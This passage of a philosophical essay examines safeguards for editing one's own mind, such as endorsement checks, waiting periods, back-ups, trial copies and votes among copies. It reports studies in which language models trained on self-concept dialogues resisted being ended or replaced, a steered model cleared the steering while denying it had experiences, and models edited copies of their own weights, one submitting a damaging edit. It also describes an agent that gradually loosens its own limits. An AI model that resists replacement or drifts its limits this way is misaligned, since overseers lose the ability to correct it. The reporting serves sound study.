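Ana could also ask a friend whether an edit would be true to who she really is, but the answer may depend on the friend's own values. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) reports that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Suppose a gay man believes that his attraction to men is sinful. One friend may think the attraction is the real him, and another may think the belief is, although both know the same facts about his mind.

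Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses such findings to challenge the lesson philosophers usually draw from addiction, that rejecting a desire is enough to make it foreign to a person. His character Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In a second version, she feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug. People tend to see this aversion as truly hers, even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that in both cases people see whichever desire leads to something good as part of her true self.

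Knobe then considers a case with no moral difference between the two desires. Sandra, a student, keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but whenever she reflects, she decides that she ought to study another. She wants to lose her desire to read about the first. Knobe reports that in cases like this, most people think the urge belongs to her true self more than the considered judgment does, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's theory would suggest. He gives no figures for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the general finding about good and bad desires.

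Frankfurt could reply that he was explaining what makes a desire someone's own, and that a poll about true selves can't refute him. The people in these studies were also judging others, and Ana may know things about herself that no observer does. But the example of the unwilling addict is persuasive partly because it seems obvious that his craving isn't truly his own, and that may seem obvious only because heroin is bad for people. Readers who think Huckleberry Finn's sympathy is the real Huck may likewise think so because they consider sympathy good.

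Watson's theory runs into a similar difficulty when outsiders apply it. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that people's moral views also affect what they think someone else values, and whether they think that person has been weak-willed. A panel trying to identify Ana's values before approving an edit might therefore mistake some of its own values for hers. If the panel thinks wanting credit is vulgar, it would do better to argue for that openly than to announce that the real Ana doesn't want credit.

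### What people would change about themselves

Most people seem reluctant to alter what they regard as central to who they are. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports that healthy young people were much less willing to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to their identity, such as feeling at ease socially, than traits such as memory. People seem to regard moral traits as especially central. In experiments described by Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), adults who imagined changes to another person's traits thought the person would change most if the traits were moral ones, such as empathy, and less if they were traits such as shyness.

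If Ana shares this reluctance, she would hesitate before editing her conscience, which would help protect her against edit B. But she might hesitate just as long over edit A, because losing the desire to retaliate is also a moral change. The reluctance also depends on wording. Riis and colleagues found that people stopped preferring the less fundamental enhancements when advertisements presented a drug as enabling the self they already had. Ana's colleague could likewise describe edit B as releasing the ambitious woman she has always been.

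*Volitional Personality Trait Change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two experiments, each lasting sixteen weeks, in which volunteers who began by wanting more of a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report gaining some of it, along with more of the behaviour that goes with it. This suggests that a stated wish to be different can reflect a motive strong enough to influence someone for months. But the volunteers described themselves, and someone who hopes to become outgoing may be quick to notice signs of it.

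The volunteers had to keep acting on their wish for weeks, and Riis and colleagues' participants never took a drug, so neither study can show what people would do if they could change themselves just by approving the change.

### Language models

Researchers can alter a language model's states and then ask it about the alteration. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) further trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process, the family of related models, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes about any of these. Afterwards, the models were more likely to reject proposals to end or replace whatever they had learned to identify with. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for goals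 to 52 for the running process. Their resistance to other changes fell more often than it rose.

Korsgaard's theory is open to the same kind of interference. An editor might be able to get Ana to accept or refuse a certain edit by changing her idea of who she is, without changing her values. The evidence for this is limited, because the models chose between options in imaginary scenarios and couldn't act on their choices.

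Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, examined what the model OLMo-2-32B did as well as what it wrote. They compared its internal activity on passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, extracted the difference as a pattern, and added that pattern to its activity while it worked, a technique called steering. The model had no information about the pattern except that someone had applied an undocumented "adjustment", and it had a tool for clearing it. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7% for random patterns and 4–5% for positive ones. In one conversation, it cleared the pattern in the same turn in which it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

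An endorsement check that relied on this model's statements would have missed whatever made it use the tool. Using the tool doesn't show that the model disliked its state, however. The negative pattern was active while the model was deciding, so the pattern may simply have made a reset more likely, much as it would make gloomy words more likely. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the model experiences anything.

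Stated preferences can also form a consistent overall ranking even when individual answers are unreliable. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, covering every pair of 32 qualities in both orders and eight framings, for a total of 31,744 answers. In the basic version of the question, honesty won 84% of its comparisons and pride won 10%. The ranking stayed mostly the same when the wording changed, but two of the models reversed nearly half of their individual choices when the order of the options was swapped. An endorsement check usually asks about one edit at a time, so it would depend on individual answers like these. Asking about the same edit several times, in different words and orders, would expose some of this instability, but it wouldn't show whether the model would act on the answers that stayed consistent.

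### Whether slower reflection does better

A defender of the check can fairly object that nobody should delete a desire because of a survey rating they gave a stranger in a park. Neither Watson nor Korsgaard would count such a rating, because Watson wanted judgments that a person would defend in a cool moment and Korsgaard wanted motives that survive reflection.

Some evidence supports their view. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, participants also tried three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Each extra puzzle that someone solved raised their odds of correcting a reversal by about half. Strandberg and colleagues can't tell whether this is because careful thinkers remembered their answers better or because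 they had more elaborate beliefs. Among people who accepted a reversal, puzzle scores had no clear effect on how far their attitudes moved.

Other results from the same experiments count against the reply. Giving reasons made the false answers more influential. Across the two experiments, people who accepted a reversal and only confirmed it moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, while those who also explained it moved about 30. Having to explain an answer didn't reliably help people notice that it was wrong. Even among people who did correct the answer, those who spent longer on it ended up slightly closer to the false position. In the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, people who took longer over the questionnaire were no better at catching reversals.

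This may be partly because reflection covers two activities. A person can examine whether a view is really hers, or she can build a case for it. The puzzles probably measure a habit of examining, while an interviewer who asks "Why do you agree?" invites her to build a case. Ana would do better to begin with the case against an edit and to compare the proposal with reasons she wrote down before anyone suggested it. Wu found something similar when he told fifteen language models that they had made the opposite choice from their real one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its original reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when only its choice was. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead without their reasons, though six stayed almost perfect either way. When pressed, most of the models gave up even choices they had reported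 correctly.

None of these experiments gave people months to think, full information and advisers who disagreed with one another. Such reflection might protect Ana much better than a survey does, but it might also give her more time to talk herself into edit B. The best-supported precaution is to wait and ask again. In both of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, many who had drifted to the false side had returned to their original side within a week. Someone with editing tools could have made the change permanent in the first few minutes.

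## Keeping the check outside what is being edited

Ana can guard against hasty or corrupting edits to herself by keeping a judge that the edits can't change, such as an earlier version or a copy of herself, or a friend who holds her to what she once said.

### Waiting periods and edits that expire

With a waiting period, Ana proposes an edit, waits a fixed time, and makes the edit only if she still endorses it. This prevents edits she wants only because of a passing mood. Edit B, for example, deletes her disapproval of her craving for recognition. If she would accept it only on the night of the awards dinner, a week's wait is enough to prevent it. But waiting doesn't prevent an edit she has wanted for years, and she has been tired of her shame about the craving for ten years.

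The wait could also be meaningless for an emulation. If the technician paused Ana for the week, she would wake up in the mood she was in when she stopped. Emulations could also run faster than brains, as Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. At about fifty times normal speed, Ana would have roughly a year to think before the week was over. The rule should therefore count the hours she spends awake.

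Suber suggests giving an edit a time limit, so that any injury it causes heals when the limit runs out. In the online discussion *devils offers*, a commenter compares this to changing the screen resolution in Windows XP, which went back to the old setting after some seconds in case the user could no longer see the screen. This is a good model for accidents. If a botched version of edit A, which is supposed to delete Ana's desire to retaliate, left her unable to form a decision, she would not renew the edit and would recover when it expired.

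Another commenter replies that the computer reverts only because it can't predict whether the new setting will work, and that users remain free to break their computers in a moment of weakness. The comparison also fails because Edit B, unlike a new screen resolution, can make the user want to keep it. If Ana makes the edit for March and has to renew it on the 31st, she will renew it, just as she would approve it at every January review.

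It would be safer to let the edit expire first and ask her afterwards. On 1 April she has her disapproval back, reads the messages she sent in March, and decides. She has to choose whether to keep her memories of the month. They are the best evidence of what the edit was like, but four weeks of remembered pleasure may tempt her more than any argument for the edit.

Suber warns that the harm a person does to others during a temporary edit can remain after the edit expires. If Ana takes credit for the surgeon's ideas in March, he doesn't get that credit back when her edit expires. Suber would therefore have a machine experiment when it has no important work to do or can't hurt anyone. The safest time for Ana to try edit B might be on holiday, but that trial would also be one of the least informative, because she would find little recognition to crave there.

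### Back-ups with instructions

A back-up is a stored, inactive copy of the unedited Ana. It can remedy almost any accident, provided that somebody restores it. Suber proposes that a machine write a "living will" before the edit, authorizing others to restore it from the back-up if the edit goes wrong. The will has to define "wrong" clearly enough that they carry out the machine's decision and not their own.

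For edit A, Ana might write, "Restore me if two colleagues who know me well agree that I have stopped caring whether the slots are fair." That would catch the accident in which deleting her spite also weakens her sense of fairness. A will is less help with edit B itself, since that edit is meant to remove her disapproval, but it could stop what comes next. If she had written that her friends should restore her as soon as she asked for a stronger craving, her colleague's plan to get her to double it would fail at the second step.

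The edited Ana would protest. She is competent and happy, and she thinks the woman who wrote the will had a hang-up about prizes. Suber considers it a subtle question whether restoring someone in this position is paternalism, since it goes against her present wishes but follows her earlier ones. People bind their future selves in similar ways when they sign contracts or commit themselves to a mental institution.

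Unlike those arrangements, restoring Ana from a back-up overwrites her. Shulman observes that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. That is easier to accept for one night than for five years of work and friendships. A back-up therefore protects Ana best against edits that go wrong quickly, because the longer a bad edit goes unnoticed, the more of her life someone has to erase to undo it.

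Ana also can't foresee every way an edit might go wrong. A commenter in *devils offers* would rather appoint a guardian, who can decide after seeing what has happened. In the novel *The Golden Age*, which the discussion uses as its example, characters sign contracts that let someone stop them, by force if necessary, from harming their own minds. Another commenter objects that the signer could cancel the contract first. The edited Ana will dismiss her guardian if she is free to, but a guardian she can't dismiss puts her back under the outside control that the endorsement check seemed to make unnecessary.

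### Hal 1.0 and Hal 1.1

Ana could instead try the edit on a running copy of herself and watch what happens. Her own attitudes don't change during the trial, so the edit can't produce her approval. According to Suber, the original can then destroy the copy, adopt the edit itself, keep both versions, or destroy itself if it prefers the copy even by its own standards.

A trial can be extremely thorough. Shulman imagines giving copies of an emulation psychological tests and putting them in staged situations while observing their software directly. Ana could send a copy with edit A into a hundred simulated budget meetings, have a surgeon insult the copy in each, and see who got the worst operating slots. The machine that tried to become less narcissistic and became violent would have discovered the problem by watching a copy turn violent first. The main weakness is that a trial covers only as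 much time as Ana is willing to wait. Trials can also harm the copies. Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and somebody then has to look after it or delete it.

The modified copy may think the original is the failure. In Suber's example, the original machine, Hal 1.0, and the modified copy, Hal 1.1, each want to erase the other. Each would be deciding for the other what Hal should be like. Suber says that whether this is justified depends partly on their competence and on whether a copy counts as the same person. He says the question of murder comes first. He doesn't choose between them, but the endorsement check gives the decision to Hal 1.0, so using it requires a reason to favour the earlier version.

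Hal 1.0 can't have authority over Hal 1.1 just because it is older. If older versions always outranked newer ones, Hal 0.9 could overrule Hal 1.0, and a woman's six-year-old self could overrule her. A promise is a more plausible reason, though few people would hold anyone to a promise to be erased. Suppose Hal agreed, before making the copy, that the original would decide. Hal 1.1 would remember agreeing as clearly as Hal 1.0 does.

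A better reason to defer to Hal 1.0 is that the edit may have caused Hal 1.1's approval of itself, but it can't have caused Hal 1.0's disapproval. Hal 1.1 can fairly reply that it remembers being Hal 1.0 and also knows what the new condition is like, whereas Hal 1.0 knows only one of the two. How much that experience is worth depends on what the edit changed. If it cured Hal's migraines and left its standards alone, Hal 1.1 is the better judge. If it changed what Hal cares about, Hal 1.1 judges its new life by its new values, so Hal 1.0 should decide.

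So Ana should listen closely to a copy with edit A, who still believes in fair schedules and can report whether life is better without the spite. If a copy with edit B says she has never been happier, Ana should discount that report. The original Ana therefore has good grounds for refusing edit B, but not for erasing the copy. If she stored the copy instead, she could still change her mind.

### Voting copies

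Another commenter in *devils offers* suggests making many copies of oneself and letting a majority, or two thirds, rescue any copy that has made an error it can't undo. The same vote could approve edits. Suppose Ana stores a copy of herself every month and wakes the last twelve to vote whenever she considers an edit. If only the copy from the night of the awards dinner favours edit B, the edit loses eleven to one. The vote can also catch changes that didn't come from edits. If Ana has spent six months among colleagues who admire self-promotion, half the voters are copies from before she met them.

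A vote is much less useful against mistakes that all the copies share. If eleven independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Eleven copies of Ana made at the same moment and given the same facts would nearly always agree, so their majority would be right only about 70% of the time.

A patient editor could also gain a majority of the votes. Suppose that five old copies of Ana have a vote each, and that every new version of her gets one too. She makes an edit with an unnoticed side effect, a slight taste for power. The new Ana then proposes five more edits, such as a better memory for names and a liking for olives, and the old copies approve them all because each is harmless. Each edit adds another voter with a taste for power, so there are now six such voters. They propose deleting the five old copies and win by six votes to five.

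Ana could prevent this by giving the old copies a veto that no number of newcomers can outvote. But then Ana as she is today would have the final say for as long as any of her descendants lived. The old copies would also struggle to know when to use the veto, because an Ana who was really growing wiser might go through the same series of small changes and eventually want to retire the versions of herself who no longer understood her.

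### Pledges

A pledge leaves the later self in charge but makes breaking the rule expensive. Gandhi, who gets a million dollars for each pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill, means to stop after five. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he swear an oath, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. If losing them would be as bad for him as losing ten million dollars, the sixth pill is a terrible bargain, even for a man who no longer minds becoming more violent. (The historical Gandhi owned very little, so the friend would have had a weak hold on him.)

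The penalty works only while the later self still cares about it. If Ana's penalty were a large gift to the surgeon she resents, edit A would weaken it by removing her resentment. She should choose a penalty that she would mind just as much after any of the proposed edits.

She also needs a friend who won't renegotiate. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi after five pills would love to make a new pledge, to stop at 90% of his original reluctance. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes an agent that moves its limit this way, each time allowing itself to fall to 95% of its current level. The second limit is 90.25% of the original level, and after fourteen rounds the agent is below half.

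The essay argues that such shifts are hard to detect, because the bad behaviour may appear only many edits later. Forbidding the agent to change the same trait twice in a row wouldn't help, since it may not want to change that trait further until much later. Gandhi's friend should therefore count pills rather than wait for signs of violence. Counting is easy when the pills are identical, but an emulation's edits would vary in size.

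Threatening one's later selves can also go wrong when nobody is trying to corrupt them. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats a person's successive selves as players in a game, and gives an example in which they keep punishing one another in a stable pattern. If Ana attached a ruinous penalty to every edit of her character, she might keep suffering from her distrust long after the reason for it had gone.

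### A model that edited a copy of itself

A recent experiment combined several of these devices. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open language model with 27 billion weights the tools to edit itself. The model was losing marks on maths problems because many of its answers reached the length limit before they were finished. It could read its weights, write new values into a copy and compare the copy's answers with its own, but it couldn't do any training. The model doing the editing stayed fixed throughout, like Hal 1.0.

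In the version with the strictest check, Fan and colleagues also set aside problems that the model could neither read nor use. When it had settled on an edit, their software tested the edited copy once on 256 of them, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. They measured each submitted edit again on 490 further problems. In three of the first eight sessions (3, 4 and 7), the model's own tests led it to drop everything it had tried. The other five went as follows, with changes in percentage points:

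| Session | Change on the reserved problems | Model's decision | Change on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

The model therefore withdrew five times out of eight, and its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain in session 1 was small enough to be chance.

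A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion weights, worked without a reserved test. It tried its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal a loss, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to 0%. The missing test doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models, since the larger one gained 1.1 points in an earlier session without such a test. But testing the edit on problems the smaller model could normally solve would have exposed the damage at once. Ana would repeat its mistake if she judged edit B only by whether it relieved her shame, which it is sure to do.

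Fan and colleagues also had the larger model repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten one small block of weights with noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The model found and fixed the faulty part, but it also altered nineteen healthy parts because it had misdiagnosed the damage as widespread. The repaired copy solved 33% of new problems, but it would have solved 55% with only the faulty part fixed. Ana therefore has good reason to test the parts of an edit separately, even when the whole edit seems to help.

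*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) proposes accepting an edit only if it improves results on validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it could fit, under a cap. Edits accepted under this rule don't raise the agent's true error rate. The size of the margin matters a lot. In the sessions above, a margin of two points would have led to every decision the model made after the reserved test, but a margin of three would have rejected its best edit.

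The experiment doesn't test what happens over a long series of edits, because every session began from the original weights and no edited version ever judged the next edit. Fan and colleagues want each new version to be tested for safety as well as performance, then confirmed by a person before anyone uses it.

The comparison with Ana is limited mainly because a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of the model's output, whereas there is no agreed answer key for motives. Ana could write down 256 situations in which a colleague criticizes her or wins a prize she wanted, lock them away, and test an edited copy on them, but someone would have to mark the copy's behaviour. If Ana marked it, the score would measure agreement with her present values. If a panel did, the score would partly measure agreement with the panel's values.

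This hardly matters for edit A, because Ana, the surgeon and the patients all want a fair schedule. She could run the trial, adopt the edit for a month and then renew it with some confidence. The markers would disagree about edit B, since it isn't clear whether a woman who enjoys praise without shame has got better or worse. The devices can ensure that Ana still has her disapproval when she decides, but she will also still be tired of it and may approve the edit anyway.

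### What a lock keeps out

Preventing all changes to an agent's values blocks improvement as well as corruption. Shulman describes how a state could staff its police with copies of one saved emulation and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its values could drift. Such a force could indefinitely defend either a liberal constitution or a totalitarian regime. A commenter in *devils offers* describes a similar problem for an individual in *The Golden Age*, where a character called Orpheus has altered his brain so that his values can never change, and he ends up as out of touch as a crusader would be in modern Rome.

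Ana could compromise by having the veto lapse after twenty years, or by letting the old copies give it up once the newer ones persuade them. This seems better than a permanent veto, since she probably still has things to learn. But someone who wants to corrupt her could also wait twenty years or persuade the old copies to give up the veto.

Copies of a person can't supply what the original lacks. Suppose Huckleberry Finn were an emulation and took every precaution before deleting his sympathy for Jim. He waits a week, and his conscience still torments him for helping Jim. He tries the edit on a copy, who hands Jim over without a qualm, and Huck thinks the copy has finally done right. He wakes eleven stored copies of himself, and they vote for the edit because they all grew up where he did. Jim could tell him what is wrong with the edit, but he has no vote because he isn't a copy of Huck.
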